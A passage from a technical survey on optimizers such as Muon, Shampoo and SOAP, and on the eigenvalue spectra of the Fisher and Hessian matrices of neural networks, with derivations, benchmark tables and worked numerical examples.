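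The formula doesn't show which side is right, since (DDᵀ)^(-1/2) D and D (DᵀD)^(-1/2) both equal UVᵀ. The curvature that Muon supposedly estimates is also a poor approximation of the Fisher matrix, because it is computed from one average gradient and shrinks to zero at a minimum, where the Fisher matrix generally doesn't. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) proves that Muon converges faster than gradient descent, but the proof assumes that the output side of the Hessian equals DDᵀ, the matrix whose inverse square root Muon applies.

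Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, offer an explanation that needs no curvature estimate at all. Steepest descent chooses the ΔW that minimizes

⟨D, ΔW⟩ + ½λ‖ΔW‖²,

where the first term is the sum of products of matching entries and λ is a constant. The answer depends on how one measures the length ‖ΔW‖. The usual root of the sum of squares gives gradient descent. The largest absolute entry gives the signs of the gradient, which is Adam without its running averages. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, gives UVᵀ. One fixes the norm before training, so Bernstein and Newhouse class all these methods as first-order.

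They justify the spectral norm with a bound on the loss. For a linear model with squared error and inputs scaled to squared length n_in, the loss after a step exceeds its linear prediction by at most

½ (n_in / n_out) ‖ΔW‖²,

where n_out is the number of outputs. The exact excess is the average of ‖ΔW x‖² over the training inputs, divided by 2n_out, and up to a constant this is the quadratic form of the Fisher matrix. The two accounts therefore both describe steepest descent, but with different rulers. The natural gradient measures a step by its effect on the inputs that actually occur, and Muon by its effect on the worst possible input of the same length. Muon's measure is cruder, but requires no data to estimate.

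Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *Clarifying Shampoo* that Shampoo's update is Muon's, multiplied on the left and right by matrices that depend on the accumulated statistics. Bernstein and Newhouse leave the precise role of running averages open, but these matrices help, so past gradients contain useful information that a fixed norm leaves out. The benefit probably doesn't come from approximating the full matrix of gradient products. Eschenhagen and colleagues compared ways of reshaping parameters that aren't matrices, such as the four-dimensional filters of an image network. Treating them as one long vector makes Shampoo use the exact matrix, with no Kronecker approximation, and this did worse than reshaping them into matrices. K-FAC has similarly outperformed the exact natural gradient it is supposed to approximate.

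Their explanation is that Muon forces every update to have equal singular values, whereas Shampoo requires this only on average over time. For the KL version, if Q = L^(-1/2) D R^(-1/2), the equations for the factors imply that the average of QQᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Individual updates can still be larger in some directions than in others, depending on the gradient.

### Comparisons in pretraining

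Eschenhagen and colleagues trained language models with the Llama 3 architecture on web text and tuned each optimizer separately. They recomputed Shampoo's inverse roots at every step and used exact singular value decompositions for Muon, so that computational shortcuts would not affect the comparison. The table gives the average validation perplexity, the exponential of the loss, over ten seeds with batches of 256 sequences. A budget of 1× is roughly the standard amount of data for a model of that size.

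| Model and token budget | AdamW | Muon | Shampoo, p = 1/4 | Shampoo, p = 1/2 | KL-Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 million parameters, 1× | 27.74 | 25.68 | 25.36 | 25.26 | 24.95 |
| 320 million parameters, 8× | 20.93 | 20.67 | 20.62 | 20.52 | 20.33 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 1× | 15.96 | 15.11 | 15.03 | 14.85 | 14.96 |

For the largest model, Muon's loss is 0.055 lower than AdamW's, and the best Shampoo version's is another 0.017 lower. These gains are for equal numbers of training tokens, not equal training time, and they are sensitive to details. With Shampoo's default stabilizing constant instead of a tuned one, the p = 1/4 version does slightly worse than Muon. Using the usual Newton–Schulz iteration raises Muon's perplexity from 25.68 to 26.08.

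Such details may explain why earlier benchmarks disagree about SOAP. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found SOAP and Muon effectively tied on a model with 130 million parameters, with losses of 3.191 and 3.192. According to Eschenhagen and colleagues, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that SOAP performed best on models with up to 210 million parameters but worse than both AdamW and Muon on larger ones.

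Some of SOAP's problems at scale may come from its standard implementation, which recomputes the eigenvectors only every ten or so steps and leaves out the current gradient when it does (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026). With very large batches, the loss of a model with 621 million parameters oscillated before it settled, and a model with 8 billion parameters diverged. Recomputing the eigenvectors at every step, with the current gradient included, removed this instability. Fitting the factors with the KL measure suppressed the remaining spikes, and the resulting method, KL-SOAP, did slightly but consistently better than Muon on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Muon with exact orthogonalization also did slightly better than standard Muon, so part of KL-SOAP's advantage may come from the inexact Newton–Schulz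 iteration in standard Muon.

The same team at NVIDIA compared Muon with AdamW on larger runs. On a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, Muon with batches of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss after a trillion tokens than AdamW with batches of 25 million. Muon averaged higher than AdamW on coding benchmarks (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The Muon run also started with small batches and increased them gradually, unlike the AdamW run, so the optimizer isn't the only difference. Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse.

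Muon needs less computation and memory than SOAP. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, Muon stores 1 million numbers besides the weights, AdamW 2 million and SOAP 6 million. Yu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 760 million parameters for 29,550 steps. SOAP reached a validation loss of 2.791, against 2.847 for AdamW, but took 2.31 times as long as AdamW. Muon took 1.15 times as long. Yu and colleagues' own method, FOAM, drops Shampoo's output-side factor, keeps the input-side one and adds a single scale for each output unit. It reached 2.796 in 1.17 times AdamW's time. This agrees with Benzing's finding that the input factor matters much more than the output factor in K-FAC.

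Outside pretraining, the advantage of these methods is smaller. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites an estimate that Muon needs up to half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same pretraining loss, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar figure. But in the second paper's fine-tuning experiments, the two optimizers had almost identical losses at their best learning rates. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that Muon and SOAP reached an 18% lower loss than AdamW in the same number of epochs, but each epoch took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP.

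Muon can also overload individual experts in mixture-of-experts models. In Hernanz's experiments on models with 55 and 108 million active parameters, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received four to seven times its fair share of tokens early in training. On the smaller model, halving Muon's learning rate removed most of the increase in the load balancer's correction and slightly improved the loss.

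### Adding curvature to Muon

*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* reports that exact Gauss-Newton steps reached a target loss in 54 updates, while SOAP needed 292, so there seems to be room for better curvature estimates. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* argues that Muon already accounts for the output side. If so, compared with K-FAC, Muon lacks only the correction for correlated inputs.

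Che (2026), in *Second-Order Muon Done Right*, adds both of K-FAC's factors to Muon. With A for the layer's inputs and G for its backpropagated signals, the update, called Go-Muon, is

ΔW ∝ -G^(-1/4) · orth(G^(-1/4) D̄ A^(-1/4)) · A^(-1/4),

where orth replaces all singular values by 1. This is steepest descent when one measures a step by the largest singular value of G^(1/4) ΔW A^(1/4), so it combines Muon's norm with a tempered version of K-FAC's metric. The outer factors are necessary. Che gives a 2 by 2 example in which leaving them out makes the step point uphill. *FISMO* (2026) combines Fisher factors with orthogonalized momentum in a similar way.

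Go-Muon computes G from observed labels. Che proves that, at the network's outputs, the resulting error is at most three times the distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label frequencies. This bounds only the absolute error, and Che notes that the relative error can still be large when the predictions are nearly certain.

The measured gains are mixed. Over three seeds on Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, Go-Muon lowered the average training loss by 0.38% compared with Muon, and on Tiny Shakespeare by 3.71%. On modular addition, a toy arithmetic task, it reached 99% accuracy on unseen examples after 290 updates instead of 2,320 for one modulus, and after 220 instead of 4,520 for another, with one seed each. Computing the factors only every fourth step cut the time per step by about 20%. These tasks are tiny compared with the runs at NVIDIA, and the largest gain was on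 modular addition, the least realistic of them.

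## The eigenvalues at random initialization

Correcting for curvature speeds up training only if the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are widely spread. Computing all of them is impractical for a network with millions of weights. Before training, however, the weights are random, and in a wide network the randomness largely averages out, so a few numbers per layer determine the main features of the spectrum. Almost all the eigenvalues are close to zero, and a few grow in proportion to the width.

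### Signal sizes and overlaps

Karakida and colleagues derive this with a mean-field approximation, which Amari and colleagues also used to justify the unit-wise form. They consider a fully connected network with L weight matrices and Gaussian outputs, and let the width M grow while the number of outputs C stays fixed. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ_w²/M, and the offsets have variance σ_b². Dividing the weight variance by M keeps the pre-activations the same size in wide and narrow networks. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

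Each pre-activation is then a sum of many independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian. Four numbers describe each layer:

- Q_l is the average squared activation in layer l, for one input.
- Q'_l is the average product of a unit's activations on two different inputs. It measures how much their signals overlap.
- B_l is the sum over the layer's units of the squared derivative of one network output with respect to the pre-activation.
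- B'_l is the same sum with the square replaced by the product of the derivatives for two different inputs.

The forward numbers follow from the layer below, starting from Q_0 = 1 and Q'_0 = 0:

Q_l = E[φ(s)²], Q'_l = E[φ(s) φ(s')],

where s and s' are Gaussian with variance σ_w² Q_(l-1) + σ_b² and covariance σ_w² Q'_(l-1) + σ_b². The backward numbers follow from the layer above, starting from B_L = B'_L = 1:

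B_l = σ_w² B_(l+1) E[φ'(s)²], B'_l = σ_w² B'_(l+1) E[φ'(s) φ'(s')].

The backward recursion assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. This assumption gives accurate predictions in experiments, and Greg Yang later proved that the recursion holds without it for a wide class of activation functions.

The overlap matters most for the largest eigenvalue. A ReLU layer with σ_w² = 2 and no offsets keeps the size Q at 1 but raises the overlap of two unrelated inputs from 0 to 1/π (about 0.32), because ReLU activations are never negative. Offsets also create overlap because they add the same number to a unit's pre-activation for every input.

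### The mean, the spread and the largest eigenvalue

Suppose that all the layers, including the input, have width M. The network then has about (L - 1)M² weights, because the last matrix has only CM entries. The theorems combine the four numbers per layer into two constants, which have nothing to do with the condition number κ:

κ₁ = (1/(L - 1)) Σ_l B_l Q_(l-1), κ₂ = (1/(L - 1)) Σ_l B'_l Q'_(l-1),

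where l runs from 1 to L. For large M, the eigenvalues of the training-set Fisher satisfy

- mean = C κ₁ / M
- mean square = C (L - 1) [ (1 - 1/N) κ₂² + κ₁²/N ]
- largest = (L - 1) [ (1 - 1/N) κ₂ + κ₁/N ] M.

As the width M grows, the mean eigenvalue shrinks, the mean squared eigenvalue stays constant, and the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to M. A few eigenvalues must therefore be very large and the rest tiny. The largest eigenvalue also grows with depth, since each layer adds a positive term to the sums.

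The formula for the mean also limits the number of large eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to about C(L - 1)κ₁M and none is negative, so at most about C(L - 1)κ₁M/k of them can exceed any fixed k > 0. This bound is of order M, out of order M² eigenvalues in total, and it holds for any number of inputs.

The result can fail if a network has no offsets and its activation function averages to zero over a Gaussian variable, as tanh does. The overlaps are then zero in every layer, so κ₂ is zero and terms that the theorem neglects can matter. The result also requires the number of outputs, C, to stay fixed. If C grows in proportion to M, Karakida and colleagues show only that the largest eigenvalue lies between order M and order M².

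### The dual matrix and the neural tangent kernel

The proof replaces the P by P Fisher matrix with a much smaller one. For a single output, let J be the N by P matrix whose rows are the gradients of the output on the N inputs. The Fisher matrix is JᵀJ/N, and the dual matrix JJᵀ/N has the same non-zero eigenvalues but only N rows. Its entry for inputs m and n is the inner product of their gradients, divided by N.

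Within one layer, this inner product is the product of two simpler ones, one between the layer's inputs and one between the backward derivatives. In a wide network they are close to M Q'_(l-1) and B'_l for two different inputs, and to M Q_(l-1) and B_l when the two inputs are the same. Adding up the layers gives a dual matrix that is approximately

((L - 1)M/N) × (a matrix with κ₁ on the diagonal and κ₂ everywhere else).

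Multiplying such a matrix by the vector of N ones gives κ₁ + (N - 1)κ₂ in every position, which leads to the formula for the largest eigenvalue. Any vector whose entries sum to zero is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue κ₁ - κ₂. The dual matrix therefore has one largest eigenvalue, and the other N - 1 equal κ₁ - κ₂. With C outputs, the gradients of different outputs are nearly perpendicular in a wide network, so the largest eigenvalue occurs C times.

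Without the factor 1/N, the dual matrix is the neural tangent kernel, JJᵀ. It determines how the predictions change during training. Let e be the vector of errors on the N inputs. Under gradient descent on half the mean squared error with very small steps, the errors change at the rate

de/dt = -(1/N) JJᵀ e,

so the error along an eigenvector with Fisher eigenvalue λ decays like exp(-λt). As Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, explain, the kernel stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. The eigenvalues at initialization then determine the speed of the entire run.

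### A linear network with three weight layers

We can do the whole calculation by hand for a linear network with L = 3, M = 1,000, one output, 100 inputs, σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.1. Because σ_w² = 1, each layer simply adds 0.1 to the size and the overlap. The backward numbers all equal 1.

| Weight layer | Input size Q_(l-1) | Input overlap Q'_(l-1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
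| 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Dividing the sums by L - 1 = 2 gives κ₁ = 1.65 and κ₂ = 0.15. The mean eigenvalue is 1.65/1,000 = 0.00165, and with about 2 million weights the eigenvalues sum to 3,300. The largest is 2 × (0.99 × 0.15 + 0.0165) × 1,000 = 330. By the rank bound, at most 100 eigenvalues are non-zero, so the 99 besides the largest average (3,300 - 330)/99 = 30. The learning-rate limit, 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, is about 0.006.

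Karakida and colleagues simulated this network and its tanh and ReLU versions, with 100 random draws each. The measured statistics agreed well with the formulas at large widths, and the mean agreed even at small widths.

A step along the outlier's eigenvector of ones raises the outputs for all 100 inputs by about the same amount. Training therefore corrects the average error over the inputs at a rate of 330, and the differences between inputs at a rate of about 30, which is 11 times slower.

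The 99 smaller eigenvalues are equal only in the limit of infinite width. At finite width, the inner products between inputs are not exactly zero, which spreads the eigenvalues out. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on the eigenvalues of random covariance matrices, gives the size of this spread. For 100 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues lie between about 14 and 52. The randomness of the weights spreads them further, but their average stays at 30.

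Changing one number at a time shows what drives the outlier.

| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Average of the other non-zero ones | Learning-rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 330 | 30 | 0.0061 |
| Width 2,000 | 660 | 60 | 0.0030 |
| 1,000 inputs | 303 | 3 | 0.0066 |
| 10 weight layers | 4,600 | 100 | 0.0004 |

Doubling the width doubles all the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves their ratio at 11, so a wider network needs a smaller learning rate but is no worse conditioned. Adding inputs hardly changes the largest eigenvalue but splits the same total among more small eigenvalues, so the ratio rises to 101. Depth raises both the largest eigenvalue and the ratio, because the offsets make the inputs overlap more in every layer.

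More than one direction still matters as the ratio grows. One measure of how many matter is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, which is 55 in the original example. As N grows, the mean-field formulas give a limit of (κ₁/κ₂)² = 121. *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant* (2025), whose title refers to this measure, treats the infinite-width kernel for general inputs, but only at random initialization.

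### Tests of the learning-rate limit

The learning-rate limit applies near a minimum of the loss. To use it, Karakida and colleagues assume that the weights at the minimum have the same random distribution as the initial weights. They tested whether the resulting formula predicts when training diverges, using tanh, ReLU and linear networks with four weight layers and ten outputs, at many widths and learning rates. Momentum of 0.9 raised the limit by a factor of 1.9.

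In the first test, the inputs were 100 Gaussian vectors, and a second random network of the same kind supplied the targets, so the assumption was true by construction. After 100 steps, the loss had exploded at learning rates above the predicted limit. It had also exploded in some runs below the limit, but the range of learning rates where this happened shrank as the networks became wider.

The second test used MNIST, with one pass through 50,000 images in batches of 500. A minimum for MNIST need not resemble a random draw of weights, but the formula again predicted the boundary well. The results on CIFAR-10 were almost the same. Karakida and colleagues suggest that the formula works because the weights of a wide network move very little during training. The tests show only that the formula is a good guide to divergence in short runs of fully connected networks.

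### Softmax outputs and single layers

For softmax outputs, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, prove that the mean eigenvalue is still of order 1/M and the largest still of order M. None of the three statistics exceeds its value for Gaussian outputs, because the output Fisher has no eigenvalue above 1. They find C outliers of order M. These outliers coincide in the limit for Gaussian outputs, but the output Fisher spreads them apart for softmax outputs. In simulations with ten classes, the ten largest eigenvalues were scattered well away from the bulk.

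One of the C outliers should disappear as the number of inputs grows, because adding the same constant to all the outputs doesn't change the softmax probabilities. With two classes, the prediction depends only on z₁ - z₂, so the network effectively has one output and one outlier. If the linear network above had ten outputs and predicted ten classes with equal probability for every input, the output Fisher would have the eigenvalue 0.1 nine times and 0 once, and the network would have nine outliers of about 33.

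The blocks for individual layers have outliers too, except in the first layer. In the linear network, the largest eigenvalues of the three diagonal blocks are 10, 110 and 210, which add up to 330. The other non-zero eigenvalues average 10 in every block. The first layer has no outlier because the theory assumes that inputs have zero overlap, whereas real images generally overlap. Methods that keep only the diagonal blocks, such as K-FAC, therefore still use an ill-conditioned matrix and need damping.

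Studies of the neural tangent kernel often write each weight as σ_w/√M times a parameter with variance 1, and train that parameter. This divides the squared gradients by M, so the eigenvalues no longer depend on the width, and it gives the offsets more influence. For the linear network, the kernel's largest eigenvalue becomes 99 × 0.6 + 3.6 = 63 and the others average 3, so their ratio rises from 11 to 21. This ratio still grows with the number of inputs. The outlier therefore remains, although the learning rate no longer depends on the width.

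### Removing the outliers

The direction of an outlier is the gradient of one output, averaged over all the inputs. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, use this to remove it. If the network subtracts from each output its average over the inputs, the average gradient becomes zero, and the Fisher matrix becomes

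F - Σ_k m_k m_kᵀ,

where m_k is the old average gradient of output k. In the linear network, m has squared length 330, which is exactly the outlier. What remains has eigenvalues averaging 30, and the learning-rate limit rises by a factor of up to 11. A separate trainable offset can restore the average output. Its gradient is 1 for every input, so it adds only an eigenvalue of 1.

Batch normalization in the last layer does this subtraction and also divides each output by its standard deviation. The division changes the eigenvalues only by a constant factor. For a fixed number of inputs N, the largest eigenvalue still grows with M after the subtraction, like the 30 in the example. If N grows in proportion to M, in theory the largest eigenvalue is at most of order √M, and in simulations with N = M it stayed roughly constant as the width grew.

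With batch normalization in all the hidden layers but not in the last layer, the largest eigenvalue for non-negative activations such as ReLU still grows at least in proportion to the width M. The activation comes after the normalization, so the last layer's input still has a positive mean. For a width of 1,000 and 100 inputs, Karakida and colleagues' formula gives a lower bound of about 160 on the largest eigenvalue. Layer normalization doesn't prevent this growth even in the last layer, because it averages over the outputs instead of over the inputs.

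They confirmed the effect on training with ReLU networks with three weight layers, 1,000 Gaussian inputs and targets from a random network. Without normalization, the largest usable learning rate fell as the width grew. With the mean subtracted, larger rates worked and the limit no longer depended on the width. They computed the averages over all the training inputs, whereas batch normalization in practice uses small batches. Many networks also leave their outputs unnormalized, so the result doesn't explain the success of batch normalization in general.

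### Exact spectra for one hidden layer

Mean-field theory gives a few statistics of the eigenvalues, while random matrix theory can give their whole distribution, though for simpler networks. In *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, Pennington and Worah (2018) consider a network whose input, hidden layer and output all have the same width, with Gaussian weights, no offsets and an activation function f that averages to zero. They average over infinitely many Gaussian inputs and find no eigenvalue that grows with the width. This doesn't contradict the theory of Karakida and colleagues, which excludes networks without overlaps, such as these.

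As the width goes to infinity, the distribution depends on f only through three averages over a standard Gaussian variable: η = E[f²], η' = E[f'²] and ζ = (E[f'])². The smallest eigenvalue is η - ζ, and the largest is

½ [ η + η' + 6ζ + √((η' - η)² + 64ζ²) ].

The table uses these averages for four activation functions, all scaled so that η = 1. The last column is Pennington and Worah's measure of spread, the mean of the squared eigenvalues divided by the square of their mean, which would be 1 if all the eigenvalues were equal.

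| Activation function | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Measure of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Error function | 0.086 | 7.51 | 2.4 |
| ReLU, shifted to mean zero | 0.267 | 6.38 | 1.7 |
| Best possible by this measure | 0.923 | 2.25 | 1.1 |

The linear network has the widest spread, and half of its eigenvalues are zero because M² of its 2M² weight directions are redundant. Every nonlinear activation function gives a positive smallest eigenvalue. The best function is (x + √6(x² - 1))/√13, but it grows so quickly for large x that it may be too unstable to use.

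To test whether the spread of the eigenvalues matters for training, Pennington and Worah started networks of width 128 close to a minimum and measured how much one gradient step of the best length could lower the loss. Within two families of activation functions, the loss reduction closely followed the measure of spread. The test covers a single step near a minimum, where the Fisher matrix should describe the loss best. They also found that the smallest eigenvalues approach their limits slowly as the width grows, so simulations of small networks can be misleading.

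Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Benigni and Paquette treat a two-layer network with one output and a number of inputs proportional to the number of weights. For 1,000 input features and 1,000 hidden units, this is on the order of a million inputs. If the number of inputs is only proportional to the width, the first layer's weights just add a constant to every eigenvalue of the kernel, and the second layer determines the shape of the spectrum. With a million inputs, the first layer determines the shape of the bulk, and Benigni and Paquette derive a formula for it. They leave out the outliers, whose number grows with the width, and assume inputs without structure.

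The bulk can also have structure. For ReLU networks with d inputs in which only the output weights are trained, *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (2025) finds three groups of eigenvalues, at about (2d + 1)/(4π), 1/4 and 1/(2π(d + 2)). For d = 100 these are 16, 0.25 and 0.0016. For linear networks, *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) derives the full eigenvalue distribution at the global minimum, where the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix.

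### Depth and dynamical isometry

A poor choice of initial weights can make deep networks much worse conditioned. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025) measures the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel in networks with sine activations, and finds that with two existing initializations, the kernel becomes extremely ill-conditioned as depth increases. Dynamical isometry, a condition designed to prevent such problems, requires all the singular values of the network's input-output Jacobian to be 1, so that signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the layers. Random orthogonal weight matrices can approximately achieve this with a suitable activation function.

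Hayase and Karakida (2021), in *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry*, show that the Fisher matrix still depends on depth under this condition. They consider a single input and as many outputs as hidden units, and divide the Fisher matrix by M. Let H_l be the dual matrix for the first l layers, which has one row per output. Adding a layer changes it to

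H_(l+1) = q I + W D H_l D Wᵀ,

where q is the average squared activation and D is the diagonal matrix of the activation function's derivatives. If W is orthogonal and every derivative is 1, each layer simply adds q to every eigenvalue. After L layers, all M non-zero eigenvalues equal qL.

Under approximate isometry, most of the non-zero eigenvalues still lie at the maximum. If a fraction ε of the units in each layer of an L-layer network are in a flat part of the activation function, the proportion at the maximum is about 1 - (L - 1)ε, which is 90% for L = 100 and ε = 0.001. The theory requires εL to be below 1, so fewer than 1% of the units in a 100-layer network can be in a flat part. Networks that meet this condition are therefore almost linear at initialization.

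For a single input, the Fisher matrix is then as well conditioned as it can be, apart from its zero eigenvalues, but the learning rate must still shrink in proportion to 1/L. With q = 1, the predicted limit on the learning rate is 2/L, or 0.02 for 100 layers. Hayase and Karakida trained networks of many depths on 500 images from Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, one image at a time, and accuracy collapsed at learning rates close to the predicted limit. In the deepest networks, the test loss sometimes stayed low at learning rates slightly above the limit, but the eigenvalues had moved far from their initial values.

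The single-input theory doesn't extend to large datasets. In simulations with ten layers, the largest eigenvalue matched its prediction for a few inputs but not for many. The proof also assumes a technical form of independence between the random weights and the activation derivatives, which others had proved only for Gaussian weights.

Depth is a further problem for all theories that let the width go to infinity first. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes a result by Seleznova and Kutyniok that the kernel becomes highly random if the depth is large compared with the width. A prediction for the average network is then a poor guide to any particular one. In practice, networks are usually much wider than they are deep.

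### Conditioning at finite width

Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, avoid the infinite-width limit. They bound the condition number of the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error, which equals the Fisher matrix for Gaussian outputs, and use the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. For a linear network z = WVx whose hidden layer is wider than its input and output, the bound is

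κ ≤ κ(Σ) × (σ_max(W)² + σ_max(V)²) / (σ_min(W)² + σ_min(V)²),

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ, and σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values. Badly scaled inputs therefore carry over directly to the bound, which helps explain why normalizing the data is useful.

Increasing the width improves the bound because a random matrix with many more columns than rows has nearly equal singular values. For a Gaussian matrix with 100 rows and M columns, the singular values lie roughly between √M - 10 and √M + 10, up to a common scale. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and κ(Σ) = 1, the bound is 9 for M = 400 and about 1.5 for M = 10,000.

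Karakida and colleagues find that width is harmful, but their theorem concerns the size of the largest eigenvalue, which limits the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues study the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest non-zero one, so the two results need not conflict. In the three-layer example, doubling the width doubled the largest eigenvalue and left the ratio unchanged. The networks of Zhao and colleagues also have no offsets, which removes one source of the outlier.

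For deeper linear networks, the bound is a weighted average over layers of the squared condition numbers of the weight products above and below each layer. At initialization on whitened MNIST images, which have uncorrelated features of equal variance, both the bound and the measured condition number grew quadratically with depth at a fixed width. Increasing the width in proportion to the depth slowed this growth, or reversed it if the ratio of width to depth was large enough.

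Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also help. If the singular values of a weight matrix range from 0.1 to 2, its squared condition number is 400. If the connection adds 1 to each singular value, the range becomes 1.1 to 3 and the squared condition number falls to about 7.4. This assumes that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers line up, which is approximately true for weights close to zero. In measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, skip connections lowered the condition number of the whole matrix.

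The results for nonlinear networks are much more limited. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound for networks with one hidden layer and leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. On 500 MNIST images, the condition number of such a network increased with width, the opposite of the linear case. The bounds don't account for training or cover the cross-entropy loss or transformers.

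Zhao and colleagues connect the condition number to training speed in one realistic network, a small image classifier called ResNet-20. They removed different proportions of its weights before training it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Removing weights raised the condition number and slowed training. Both effects could have a common cause, such as the loss of capacity, so the experiment doesn't prove that poor conditioning caused the slowdown.

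## The eigenvalues and eigenvectors in trained networks

The theory for random weights predicts a few very large eigenvalues and many tiny ones. Training makes the weights depend on the data, so the theory's assumptions no longer hold and researchers have to measure the eigenvalues. Most have measured those of the Hessian, and some those of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Gauss-Newton results apply directly to the Fisher matrix for softmax classifiers, because the two matrices are equal in that case. The Hessian, unlike the Fisher matrix, can have negative eigenvalues.

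### Measuring eigenvalues with matrix-vector products

The Fisher matrix of a network with 150 million parameters would take up 90 petabytes. Lanczos iteration estimates the eigenvalues of such a matrix without storing it, because it needs only products of the matrix with vectors. For a symmetric matrix H, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Multiply the latest vector by H, subtract the components along all the earlier vectors, and scale the rest to length 1. This gives the next vector.
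3. After m steps, collect the numbers q_iᵀHq_j in an m by m matrix T. Its only non-zero entries lie on the diagonal or next to it.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T, which is easy because T is small.

Each eigenvalue of T represents a group of nearby eigenvalues of H. The squared first entry of the corresponding eigenvector of T is the group's weight, the share of q₁'s squared length that lies along the group's eigenvectors. Because q₁ is random, its squared length is spread almost evenly over all directions, so the weight times P estimates the number of eigenvalues in the group.

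For example, suppose that H has 100 rows, one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, and that q₁ has equal components along all the eigenvectors. After two steps, T has rows (1.99, 9.85) and (9.85, 99.01). Its eigenvalues are 100 and 1, with weights 0.01 and 0.99. Multiplying these weights by 100 gives the correct number of eigenvalues in each group, 1 and 99. Two steps are enough because H has only two distinct eigenvalues.

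Real spectra take far more steps to resolve. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to the largest one divided by m². By this rule, the 1,200 steps used on a language model with about 150 million parameters resolve eigenvalues up to 1.4 million times smaller than the largest, while ten steps would resolve only those up to 100 times smaller.

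Rounding errors limit the number of steps because the vectors gradually stop being orthogonal, and large eigenvalues then reappear as spurious copies, known as ghost eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy after about 100 steps unless they kept every vector and repeatedly removed the overlaps, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 GPUs. For this reason, *HessFormer* (2025), which measured the Hessian of a model with 70 billion parameters, could not go beyond ten steps.

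The products can also be inaccurate. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, approximate the Hessian-vector product Hv by the difference between the gradients at θ + εv and θ - εv, divided by 2ε. On a language model with 160 million parameters, they saw isolated outliers for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. With ε = 0.00001 or 0.01, the outliers disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

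The same iteration works for the Fisher matrix, because that matrix is the second derivative of the KL divergence. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses the iteration to measure Fisher spectra for 144 components of a model at 154 points during training, with 32 steps from each of four random vectors.

### About as many outliers as classes

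Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed the Hessian eigenvalues of small trained networks exactly in 2016. Most were close to zero, and a few were much larger. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, and separately Papyan, then used Lanczos iteration on image classifiers and found roughly as many outliers as classes. The Hessians also had negative eigenvalues, but much smaller in magnitude than the outliers.

Papyan explained the outliers by averaging gradients over classes. The exact Fisher matrix of a classifier is a sum over inputs n and possible labels k,

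F = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_k v_nk v_nkᵀ, with v_nk = √p(k | x_n) u(x_n, k).

One can sort the vectors v_nk into C² groups by the true class of the input and the label k. Averaging within each group gives C² group means, and averaging the group means that share a true class gives C class means. Papyan traced the C outliers to the class means, a smaller cluster of intermediate eigenvalues to the differences between group means, and the bulk to the variation within groups. With ten classes, this gives about ten outliers and at most 90 intermediate eigenvalues.

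Class means produce outlier eigenvalues because the part their examples share adds up along a single direction. Suppose each vector in a group is the sum of a common part of length 1 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts point in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The common part then contributes one eigenvalue of 1, and the individual parts contribute 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001. Each adds 1 to the trace, but only the common part produces an outlier.

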